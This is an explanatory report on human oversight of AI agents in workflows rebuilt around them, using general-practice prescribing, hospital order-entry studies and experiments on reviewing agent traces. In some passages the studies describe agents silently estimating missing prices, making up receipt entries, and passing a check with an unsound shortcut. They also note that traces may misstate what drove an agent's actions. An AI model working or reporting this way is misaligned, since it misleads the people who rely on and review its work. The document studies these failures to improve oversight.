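# Overseeing AI agents in workflows rebuilt around them

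## What changes when a process is rebuilt around AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and changing things in other systems. It might search a database, edit a file, send a message or place an order. Organisations now use agents in their workflows. A workflow is the ordered steps, people, systems and hand-offs an organisation uses to get a piece of work done. Some organisations give an agent one step and leave the rest unchanged, while others redesign the process around what software can do, so its steps no longer match the old ones. Oversight is harder in a rebuilt workflow because the people who used to catch mistakes along the way may no longer be part of it.

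Companies are already rebuilding work around AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Those companies are Anthropic's customers, so they are not a representative sample. But *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures from Singapore that are consistent with this finding. There, 28.5% of firms had adopted AI, and firms reported redesigning roles (18.9%) about three times as often as cutting headcount (6.2%).

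### Automating a step or rebuilding the process

The distinction is older than AI agents. In *Reengineering Work*, Hammer (1990) complained that companies were using computers to speed up old processes instead of redesigning them. His main example was the Ford department that paid suppliers.

In Ford's old process, the purchasing department wrote an order and sent a copy to accounts payable. When the goods arrived, another department sent a receiving document, and the supplier sent an invoice. A clerk compared 14 items of data across the three documents and issued payment if they matched. The department spent most of its time on the cases where they didn't. More than 500 people worked in accounts payable in North America in the early 1980s, and management hoped that better procedures and new computer systems would cut that number by about 20%. Then Ford looked at Mazda, where accounts payable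 had five people. After allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford estimated that its own department was five times as big as it should be.

Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. The purchasing department now entered each order in a database. A clerk at the receiving dock checked each delivery against the database, accepted it if it matched an open order and sent it back otherwise. The computer matched the part number, unit of measure and supplier code, and prepared the cheque. Hammer, a consultant who sold this kind of redesign, reports a 75% cut in staff "where it has instituted this new process" but gives no final headcount.

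Ford eliminated the clerk's comparison of papers rather than speeding it up, and a different check, done by a different person in a different building, replaced only part of it. The invoice had been the supplier's own statement of what Ford owed, so a wrong price on the purchase order might have shown up as a mismatch. Without invoices, the order is the only statement of the price. Hammer does not discuss the loss of this price check. He reports that financial information became more accurate, which may well be true, and mentions that purchasing agents had to take on new responsibility for getting the details of an order right.

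Hammer, who had little patience with unplanned steps, wrote that many procedures "were not designed at all; they just happened". In one of his examples, a company sends foreign accounts to the corner desk because the person who sat there 20 years earlier spoke French. Some unplanned steps are just as useless, but the process depends on others.

### Checkpoints, records and loops

A checkpoint is a point where someone or something can notice an error and stop the work. Ford's accounts-payable clerk and the clerk on the dock both provided checkpoints.

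A chatbot's user is a natural checkpoint because the chatbot gives one output per query and the user reads it before doing anything with it. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent carries out many steps without direct human involvement. If one of those steps deletes a file or makes a payment, it has already taken effect by the time anyone reads about it.

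People usually read the trace, the record an agent system shows of its plan, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) note in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that systems often provide traces to make human oversight possible. An audit trail has to be a lasting, protected record from which someone outside the process can reconstruct what happened and under whose authority. Saved traces may not meet that standard because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, the reasoning in a trace can be wrong about what drove the agent's actions.

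Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action; and to machine learning, where the person's corrections become training data. In a workflow, it means that the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to decide before the action takes effect. A human "on the loop" instead watches while the agent acts and can step in.

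Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use "on the loop" for an even looser arrangement, in which the AI acts first and staff review flagged or sampled cases afterwards. The delay matters because a reviewer the next morning can correct an entry in a record but cannot take back tablets that the patient has swallowed. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore want hospitals to ask whether staff detect errors while they can still be corrected.

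### Five jobs at one checkpoint

A person at a checkpoint notices errors and can also stop the work, which many people who notice errors have no authority to do. Handling a case leaves a record, if only initials or a scribbled note, and makes a named person responsible for letting it through. Dealing with ordinary cases every day also keeps that person skilled enough to recognise an odd one and to do the work by hand if the software fails.

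Often nobody designed these jobs into the process. Some of the best evidence comes from British general practice, where patients on long-term medicines can request a repeat prescription without seeing a doctor. For *Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing* (2011), Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues spent 395 hours watching staff in four practices. More than half of the requests they saw did not match the patient's electronic repeat list, because the drug was missing or was listed with a different name, dose or due date. Receptionists resolved these mismatches by matching brand names to generic ones, telephoning patients and keeping notebooks of what they had learnt on the job. Doctors were often unaware of this work, and policy documents left it out.

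Data from four urban practices cannot give a national figure, but the general point has held up. *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist*, a more recent systematic review, found that receptionists play a pivotal part in safe care, often without recognition or support. The Royal College of General Practitioners' page *Repeat prescribing* says that reception staff were in the group that helped to write the first national good-practice guidance in 20 years.

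Unplanned checks can also be weak. Grant and Guthrie (2017), in *Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines*, observed eight general practices and found duty doctors signing repeat prescriptions for patients they often did not know, trusting the receptionist to have picked out the difficult ones. In one practice, a long-serving secretary could amend doses with little oversight from doctors. Only one person has this kind of knowledge, so the practice loses it when that person leaves.

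### A repeat prescription, before and after

In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman hands in a slip for her blood-pressure tablets, and the whole process takes two days. The receptionist sees that the dose on the slip differs from the one on the repeat list, rings her, and learns that the hospital changed it last month. The practice nurse sees that a kidney test is overdue and books it. The doctor reads the hospital's letter, amends the dose and signs. The pharmacist asks what else she is taking and hears about the ibuprofen she buys at the supermarket, which can interact badly with her tablets.

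In the rebuilt process she types her request into an app. An agent finds the hospital's letter in her record, updates the dose, checks the drug against her listed medicines and recent test results, orders the kidney test and issues the prescription. An automated dispensary posts the tablets. The agent's part takes a few seconds. (The case is invented but not far-fetched: Utah has a programme that lets AI models refill prescriptions.)

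| Job | Receptionist | Nurse | Doctor | Pharmacist | Rebuilt process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing errors | Sees the mismatched dose | Sees the overdue test | Judges whether the drug still suits her | Asks about other medicines | Yes, where the error shows in the record |
| Stopping work | Holds the slip and telephones | Can ask the doctor to wait | Can refuse to sign | Can refuse to dispense | Partly: a failed software check halts the request |
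| Leaving a record | Note on the slip | Entry in the record | Signature | Dispensing record | Yes, as a trace; an audit trail only if someone builds one |
| Fixing responsibility | For passing on anything doubtful | For the test | For the prescription | For the supply | No, unless the practice names someone |
| Keeping skill alive | Learns drugs and patients | Practises monitoring | Practises prescribing | Practises questioning patients | No |

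The agent does some of this better than the people did. It compares every request with every listed medicine, even on busy days. Swinglehurst and colleagues found that when a patient stopped collecting a regular drug, the software tagged the record but nothing prompted anyone to open it. An agent could close that gap by reading every tag.

The supermarket ibuprofen, however, is not in any record, and nobody now asks about it. Nobody decided to drop the question. It was probably never in a protocol, so a team working from the protocol would not have known that anyone asked it. *‘It's all about patient safety’*, an ethnography of community pharmacies, describes dispensing as full of practical judgements that policy documents tend to miss. Hospitals had the same problem when they moved doctors' orders onto computers.

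A team can only draw up such a table properly before the redesign, while it can still ask the receptionist. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar workflow record that sets out the baseline process, the agent's authority, the points of human review and the arrangements for failure. The bottom row belongs in the table because, as they explain, the tasks easiest to hand to an agent are high-volume, procedural and easy to verify, and junior staff learn their judgement on those same tasks.

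### What "no human-legible equivalent" means

A process is human-legible if a person competent in the work can follow the steps and judge whether each one was right. A rebuilt process has no human-legible equivalent if reviewers have no older version that they can follow and compare it with.

When a process is rebuilt around AI agents, nobody can compare the old and new steps one by one. Even agents that do a human's task in its original form use different methods. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents on 16 computer tasks and broke each recording into steps. At the broadest level, 83% of steps matched, almost always in the same order. One level further down, the match was 34.9% with people who used programming tools and only 7.1% with people who did not. For example, where a person laid out slides in PowerPoint, an agent wrote code.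 The models studied are now old, and the findings on the quality of their work are out of date. The mismatch in steps is probably larger in a rebuilt process, which may not keep even the broadest steps.

Error rates from the old process also stop being a baseline, because an agent's errors may be distributed differently. Grant and Guthrie cite a finding that 4.9% of prescription items in British general practice contained a prescribing or monitoring error, and 0.2% a severe one. An agent with a 3% error rate might be an improvement, but if it misreads a certain phrase in hospital letters, it may do so for every patient whose letter contains that phrase. Its errors could then affect one group of patients all at once, whereas a tired doctor's errors would have been scattered across patients.

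Human answers are also an unreliable standard for measuring accuracy. Poursoltan and colleagues mention a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half of the AI's disagreements with human staff turned out to be human errors. They also describe a problem with monitoring systems that predict harm. If a warning leads staff to prevent the harm, the prediction appears wrong, so measured accuracy drops even though the workflow is preventing harm.

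Rebuilding a process can also remove the documents that reviewers relied on. An auditor of Ford's old process could read an invoice. Hammer describes a supplier that still needed invoices after Ford stopped taking them, so it kept printing them, reconciled Ford's payments against them, and threw them away without sending them. A reviewer of the prescription agent has no such document to fall back on, only a list of database queries, tool calls and reasoning text. A plain-language summary may not help. When Wang and colleagues used software to label an agent's steps, the labels often repeated the user's instruction, such as extracting data from receipts, even where the agent had made up the entries.

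### Speed, volume and unfamiliar structure

Mitchell and colleagues describe intermediate actions that come too fast and in too great a volume for users to review meaningfully. Speed, volume and unfamiliar structure each make review harder, and each needs a different remedy.

An agent's speed is a problem when it can cause harm before a person can react. On tasks that both completed, the agents Wang and colleagues tested took 88.3% less time than people. The remedy is to make the action wait for a person, to delay its effect, or to have software block anything outside a set limit, since software can react at the agent's pace. However, waiting for a person slows the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting on human input. A manager who measures throughput will see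 that figure as a reason to remove the person from the process.

Reading everything that agents produce can take too much of people's time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Pausing each action for review would only lengthen the queue. Choosing what to read helps more, whether by sampling, sorting cases by risk, or sending people only the unusual ones.

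General practices faced this choice long before AI agents. Grant and Guthrie describe two practices that each handled about 2,000 prescription requests a week. One gave its secretary wide authority to issue and amend prescriptions, while the other sent every non-routine request to a doctor. At that volume, the second arrangement took up a lot of doctors' time, but it was still feasible.

Clearing the review queue does not make a workflow's unfamiliar structure easier to understand. One way to test whether structure is the problem is to give a competent pharmacist a single case, the full trace and an afternoon to review it. If she can judge each step, the problem was speed or volume. If she can't, delays and sampling won't help her judge the cases she sees, and her signature will mean little. Mitchell and colleagues warn that even simple questions, such as why an agent chose a tool or changed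 its plan, can be effectively unanswerable.

The remedy is to change the process or train the reviewer in it. A practice could require the agent to stop at points a pharmacist would recognise and show, for example, the old dose, the new dose and the hospital letter that justifies the change. Stopping gives up some of the speed that made the redesign attractive. The check also works only if the pharmacist can open the letter itself, because an agent that has misread the letter will summarise it wrongly too.

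## How hospital order entry removed checks nobody had listed

Hospitals rebuilt one of their central processes around software when they adopted computerized physician order entry (CPOE), in which doctors type orders into a computer instead of writing or dictating them. An order is a doctor's instruction to give a drug, run a test or otherwise treat a patient. Hospitals bought these systems largely to prevent medication errors, and most studies find that prescribing errors fell. But the paper process also included checks that no protocol listed, and some of them were lost in the switch to computers.

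### The route of a drug order

In *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system ...*, Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues (2011) describe how an intensive care unit in Riyadh handled drug orders before and after it moved from paper to computers. On paper, a doctor wrote the order and a nurse faxed it to a small pharmacy that served the unit. A pharmacist screened it, consulted the doctor if something needed changing, copied it out and dispensed the drug. From December 2006, doctors entered orders at any terminal inside or outside the unit, and the software warned them about doses, allergies and drug interactions. Pharmacists still screened the orders. Nurses learned of new orders by checking a bedside terminal.

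CPOE changed the contact between the doctor, pharmacist and nurse who handle an order. A flow chart would show little of this loss, since all three handle the order with or without CPOE. A doctor who writes an order on the ward is often within earshot of the nurse who will carry it out, so the nurse can ask about it. With CPOE, the doctor may be on another floor. *A Fit between Clinical Workflow and Health Care Information Systems* (Niazkhani, 2009) reviewed 51 publications on CPOE and clinical work. In one of the older studies, at the University of Virginia, doctors no longer communicated directly with other staff about orders, and ward secretaries were no longer part of the process. At a US veterans' hospital, nurses had trouble noticing new orders.

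When orders were on paper at Sharp, a US health system, nurses could see from the pile that a doctor had started an order, abandoned it and written another. Health Data Management's *CPOE in the Real World* reports that an abandoned order now stays in the computer as pending, which can surprise the next person who looks.

Niazkhani and her co-authors also interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacy staff at a Rotterdam hospital. Nurses were glad to stop deciphering handwriting. One used to show it to three colleagues and get three different answers. But the system let only doctors change orders. Surgical nurses used to switch patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics after three days without waiting for a doctor to tell them. Now they had to remind a doctor and wait, because the pharmacy refused requests without an electronic order. Nurses also had to sort small black-and-white labels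 that looked alike and stick each one on the right patient's card, a step they considered error-prone.

Pharmacists used to write notes on the drug chart. *Pharmacist-Physician Communications in a Highly Computerised Hospital* describes these notes as a way to help nurses give drugs correctly and to influence doctors' prescribing without interrupting anyone. For *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support ...*, Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues (2018) held focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 doctors at two English hospitals. On paper, the pharmacists would add a missing time of day, or "MR" for a modified-release tablet. With computerised order entry, those without prescribing rights had to ask a doctor to make even these small changes. Doctors at both hospitals thought pharmacists should be able to make them.

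The reasons for a prescription were also hard to find, because the software showed what had changed and when, but often not why. One doctor described seeing a dose that looked wrong and finding no explanation in the notes. The doctor would then change it, assuming that a colleague had made a mistake or accepted the system's default dose. If the colleague had chosen the dose deliberately, the change was itself an error. A conversation could have settled the matter, but how often staff talked differed between the two hospitals. In Birmingham, pharmacists could attach an electronic message to a prescription, which spared doctors interruptions. Pharmacists at the London hospital had no such tool, so they raised each request in person and could discuss it.

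### What happened in Pittsburgh

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed a commercial computerized order entry system throughout the hospital over six days in October 2002. Han, Carcillo and colleagues tested whether it had reduced deaths among children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care (*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, 2005). In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 of these children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%), compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. After the researchers adjusted for other factors linked to mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

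The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) reviews the explanations Han and colleagues proposed. Staff could no longer enter orders while a child was on the way, because the child was not yet in the system, so drugs were not ready on arrival. The system also lacked workable order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for common conditions), which slowed doctors further. A nurse then had to activate each order, and the pharmacy had to process it before the nurse could get the drug. At times the computer seemed to freeze. Doctors and nurses also spent time away from the bedside, where they might have noticed a change in the child.

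Joseph Carcillo, who co-wrote the study, gave more detail in an interview for *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). Writing an order had taken seconds, but ordering for a child entering intensive care could now take 10 to 20 clicks. The system locked the record while the pharmacist was using it, so if the child got worse after the first drug, the doctor could not order another until the pharmacist had finished. Niazkhani's review lists the same problem at the veterans' hospital. Nurses had been able to take drugs from a dispensing machine on the unit and prepare them right away, but now they had to wait for an order to go through the computer.

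Pittsburgh had lost informal checks and gained two formal ones, a nurse's activation and a pharmacist's review. On a general ward, these may be well worth the wait. For a child who needs a drug within minutes, the wait can be more dangerous than the errors the checks would catch. The paper process had worked in emergencies because staff could take a shortcut, but the new process had none.

Another study there found a significant improvement in adverse drug events (harm from medicines) after the hospital introduced CPOE. The two findings are compatible, because a system can prevent many wrong doses across a hospital and still delay the right dose for a small group of very sick children. If the hospital had looked only at drug errors, it would have judged CPOE a success.

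### Why other hospitals got different results

Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same CPOE system, but its leaders first met their counterparts from Pittsburgh to work out what had gone wrong there. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) reports that Seattle used standard order sets to make ordering faster, kept a way to obtain drugs outside the system in emergencies, and stressed that doctors and nurses should talk face to face. Mortality in the children's intensive care unit was 4.2% before the change and 3.46% in the 13 months after it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

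The Riyadh unit prepared for a year. A team from several professions converted the existing paper order sets, the hospital trained staff, and technical support was available around the clock for the first two weeks. The unit later reduced intravenous orders of more than three steps to a single step. Al-Dorzi and colleagues compared 1,638 patients admitted before the change with 898 admitted after it and found no difference in intensive-care mortality (adjusted odds ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.7 to 1.3). The study was large enough to reliably detect a rise of about five percentage points, but it could have missed one as large as Pittsburgh's, which was just under four.

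Mortality at a third children's hospital fell 20% in the 18 months after CPOE, or by about two deaths per 1,000 discharges, according to *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality ...* (Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, 2010). The researchers, led by Christopher Longhurst, examined nearly 100,000 discharges and compared deaths with the number expected from data on 42 similar hospitals. Urgent drugs also reached patients 20% sooner after a doctor ordered them, the reverse of what Han and colleagues described. But Longhurst stressed that the result was a correlation. Over the same period, the hospital had changed its intensive-care staffing, created rapid response teams and started a training programme for new nurses.

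All four studies compare a single hospital before and after a redesign. Such a study can show that an outcome changed at about the time of the redesign, and a hospital that sees deaths more than double should investigate at once. But it cannot easily separate the effect of the redesign from the effects of other changes. In Pittsburgh, the months after the change ran from October to March, so winter illness was an obvious possible explanation. Mortality was still higher than in the same five months of the previous year, which makes the season a less likely explanation but does not rule out a change in how sick the children were. Han and colleagues also adjusted for severity, but they acknowledged that their "study design precludes any statements regarding cause and effect". Stanford's comparison with other hospitals accounts for general trends in children's medicine, but not for Stanford's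 own new response teams.

Even if the redesign did cause the Pittsburgh deaths, the software may not have been the main cause. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes ...*, pointed out that the hospital had made five changes together. It had stopped staff from communicating orders before the child arrived, moved dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, separated doctors from nurses while orders were being prepared, introduced the software, and changed people's roles to suit it. Moving the pharmacy further away would slow treatment with or without a computer. Similarly, nobody can tell how much the emergency route and the order sets each contributed in Seattle.

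Pooling studies provides more data but doesn't remove the weaknesses in their designs. Prgomet, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of commercial computerized provider order entry (CPOE) ...*, found that moving from paper to CPOE was associated with an 85% fall in prescribing errors and a 12% fall in intensive-care mortality. The first figure was very uncertain, with a range from a 20% fall to a 97% fall. Mortality over the whole hospital stay showed no clear change across the four studies that reported it, including Pittsburgh's. Prgomet and colleagues rated none of the 20 studies they reviewed as methodologically strong.

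On this evidence, CPOE probably makes intensive care safer on average, and Pittsburgh's bad result was probably due in good part to how the hospital rearranged the work. That would not make Pittsburgh unusual. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality ..."* that failures in introducing such systems were all too common.

### Errors that the software made likelier

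Few hospitals had looked for the new errors that CPOE might introduce. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, did so at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, a large teaching hospital. They surveyed 261 house staff (the doctors in training who enter most orders), interviewed 32 people individually, ran five focus groups, and followed doctors and nurses at work. They found 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely. Three-quarters of the house staff reported observing each of these risks.

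The causes were ordinary. Doctors mistook the quantities in which the pharmacy stocked a drug for dosing guidance. Viewing one patient's medicines could take up to 20 screens, so doctors added a new order without cancelling the old one. Notices that an antibiotic needed renewing went on the paper chart, where doctors now working on the computer overlooked them. A doctor using a terminal where a colleague had forgotten to log out could order a drug for the wrong patient.

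Chin (2005) reports in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* that critics replied quickly. The software dated from the late 1960s, its maker had stopped selling it, and the hospital had since replaced it. David Bates, whose own research had found that order entry cut medication errors by up to 80%, objected that Koppel and colleagues had not measured whether errors rose or fell overall. That objection is right, and it means the study is only a catalogue of risks. Koppel conceded that newer systems had fixed many of the old problems but said he had seen the same dynamics in hospitals that used them. Bates agreed that a new system can create errors as well as reduce them.

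Later evidence from newer systems supports both. Prgomet and colleagues found studies in which CPOE led to duplicate prescriptions and wrong choices from drop-down menus. One of those choices was a potentially fatal dose, which someone intercepted. In the study that reported that dose, however, moderate and major errors fell from 1.8% of audited orders to 0.9%.

In *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, Amato and colleagues (2017) examined 2,522 medication error reports from six sites. Two pharmacists reviewed each report and judged 1,308 of the errors to be related to computerized order entry. The software actively contributed to 171 of these (13.1%). It did not directly cause the other 1,137, but a better system might have prevented them. The most frequent faults included wrong doses, duplicate orders and orders that never reached the right place, and a common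 result was that the patient got the drug late. A doctor who submits an order electronically may not know that it has arrived, as they would if they handed a colleague a sheet of paper.

The 13% figure doesn't measure how often CPOE causes errors, because someone has to notice an error before reporting it, and many of the reports had too little detail to establish a cause. The larger group isn't reassuring either. Staff who expect the software to catch a bad dose may look less carefully, and systems with built-in warnings still accept unsafe orders, according to PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency.

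PSNet also describes an elderly man with acute cholangitis, a dangerous infection of the bile ducts, whose antibiotics were not due until 24 hours after admission. Nurses on two shifts cared for him without asking why. The commentary attributes the delay to a series of events involving CPOE and poor communication within the team. A flow chart would still have shown the nurses as a check. If the admitting doctor had told them the antibiotics were urgent, they would have had a reason to question the schedule.

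### Listing the informal checks before a redesign

These studies suggest a method that applies equally to workflows an organisation wants to hand to an AI agent. Before redesigning anything, a team watches how people do the work, lists every informal check, and decides whether to replace or drop each one.

Koppel and colleagues used suitable techniques for the first part (shadowing, interviews and a survey of nearly all the users), though after the system was in place. Observation has to cover nights and weekends too. The doctors in Pontefract and colleagues' study said they hesitated to change another team's prescription when on call, so a check that works during normal hours may not work outside them. It helps to ask people when they last stopped or corrected something, and how they knew to, because a nurse who wouldn't say she checks prescriptions may still remember phoning a doctor about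 one.

For each check, the team records who performs it, what that person sees or hears that helps them notice an error, and which patients depend on it. The team also records which of a checkpoint's five jobs the check does, from noticing errors to keeping people skilled. A pharmacist's note on a chart might do three of these jobs. A message box can replace the record but may leave the pharmacist without any power to correct the order.

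Some checks should be dropped. Nurses in Rotterdam used to compare readings of a doctor's handwriting, which became unnecessary once orders were legible. Dropping a check knowingly means someone writes down why it is no longer needed, or is named as the person accepting the remaining risk.

For the transferred children in Pittsburgh, the list might look like this. The first three columns draw on the accounts of Han and colleagues' study, and the last is a proposal.

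| On paper | What it did | Under CPOE | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff prepared orders before the child arrived | Had drugs ready and left time to query a dose | No orders until the child was in the system | Replace: register the child when the transfer is agreed |
| Doctor and nurse worked together at the bedside | Let each notice the other's mistakes and any change in the child | Ordering drew staff away to terminals | Replace: the doctor tells the nurse every urgent order aloud |
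| Nurse took urgent drugs from a machine on the unit | Got treatment started at once | Every drug needed an electronic order first | Replace: keep an emergency route and enter the order afterwards |
| Doctor added orders as the child's condition changed | Corrected a first choice that was not working | Record locked while the pharmacist used it | Replace: accept new orders during the pharmacist's review |
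| Urgent doses could go ahead without a pharmacist's review | Saved time but gave up a check | Pharmacy processed the order first | Drop the prior review in emergencies; review the dose afterwards |

Seattle adopted versions of the measures in the second and third rows. Its experience is encouraging, but Pittsburgh had already found the gaps, and most organisations will have no earlier case to learn from.

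Managers are most likely to resist the emergency route. Carcillo thought his hospital would say there was no point in having the system if doctors could go around it. The worry is reasonable because staff may start using an easy exception for ordinary cases, and each use bypasses the software's warnings. A hospital can limit the emergency route to named drugs and situations and count how often people use it. If the count rises, either staff are abusing the route or the normal one is too slow.

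A list made this way will still be incomplete, because observers mostly see common cases. Pittsburgh's transport team brought in more than 1,000 children a year, yet someone who spent two weeks on a general ward might not have seen one arrive. The team making the change therefore has to seek out the patients for whom a delay would be most dangerous, and keep measuring their outcomes afterward. Han and colleagues similarly recommended that hospitals track deaths as well as medication errors among children who need treatment quickly.

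## How well people review what an agent has done

Someone reviewing an AI agent's work usually has too much to look at. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked five cooperating agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to produce two city names.

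Organisations still rely on people to check agents' work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. Only a few researchers have measured how many errors human reviewers catch. Their studies were mostly small and used short tasks, and the reviewers did poorly.

### What a reviewer sees

Magentic-UI, a research interface for a web-browsing agent, has the usual features. The user can see and edit a plan before the work starts. Each action then appears as a line of text with a link to a screenshot, and short summaries group the actions. A live view shows the browser, and the run ends with a final answer and an outline of the process.

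To find an error in an agent's work, a reviewer has to suspect the right thing, find evidence that would expose it and read that evidence correctly. Suppose a family asks whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save money over four visits. The agent can't find the child's ticket price, so it estimates one. The arithmetic is correct and the screenshots are genuine. To catch the estimate, the reviewer has to wonder where the child's price came from, go back to the ticket page and notice that the price isn't there.

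Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave this task to 12 employees of a large technology firm, in the first of three studies they published in February 2026. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The agent had estimated the child's price in six of them. Three people noticed, but none reached the right total.

The participants had two other tasks running at the same time. When they asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, five of ten attempts were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled through a section whose heading was in view. Ordering a pizza failed in one of nine attempts, when the log listed three items in the basket and the user believed it, but the basket held two. These rates combine the agent's mistakes with the person's failure to correct them, so they don't measure reviewing alone.

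### Three shorter displays

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display gave a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, including eight earlier participants, then judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong.

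| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show a sensible sequence of steps even when the agent carried one out badly. The specification did best, but each display was tested on a different set of tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

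For the last study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the new design and four with the original. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they averaged 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the original.

The researchers reported such differences as Hedges' *g*, an effect size. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), then applies a small correction because small samples exaggerate effects. For the time taken to catch errors, the sum is roughly:

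*g* = (229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 × 0.97 = −0.65

This is a medium-sized saving by the usual convention, which treats 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Over all answers, including those people misjudged, the effect shrinks to −0.29.

Accuracy rose only from 72.9% with the old design to 77.1% with the new one (*g* = 0.18). The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each design, so the whole improvement came from accepting two more right answers. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new design, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6 (*g* = 0.85). Green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't.

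With only 12 participants, the estimates of these effects are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new design could have made people's judgement moderately worse or a great deal better. The interval for time on caught errors (−1.54 to 0.12) also includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes it. The studies are more useful for showing how people miss errors, because participants explained their judgements. They may also overstate how well people normally review an agent's work, since many participants in the last study used the open browser to redo the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life.

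### Checks that could not have found the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work so that they could measure the reviewer's performance separately from the agent's. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a written requirement but still passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 planted defects, or 39%.

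One program had to total a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the mistake. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those they did only something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. People recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects by inspecting and editing the code. Defects therefore went unfixed most often because people chose the wrong check, although in five cases they misread the evidence.

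Reviewers were usually confident even when they failed, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the result makes sense, since someone can know how to use an agent without knowing how refunds work. An organisation that chooses reviewers for their skill with AI may therefore pass over people who would resolve more defects.

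Detection ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the 39% average is weak evidence about other kinds of work. But the conditions were favourable, since the programs were short, the requirements were written down, and participants knew that researchers were watching.

### A right answer from the wrong method

A reviewer can also approve a correct result that the agent reached by an unsound method. For a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group.

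That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could produce a badly wrong figure in a file that looked just as tidy. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors.

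The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, could check the method without reading everything. For a task that involved classifying a fly's leg as planted or swinging, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that pattern is missing, something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

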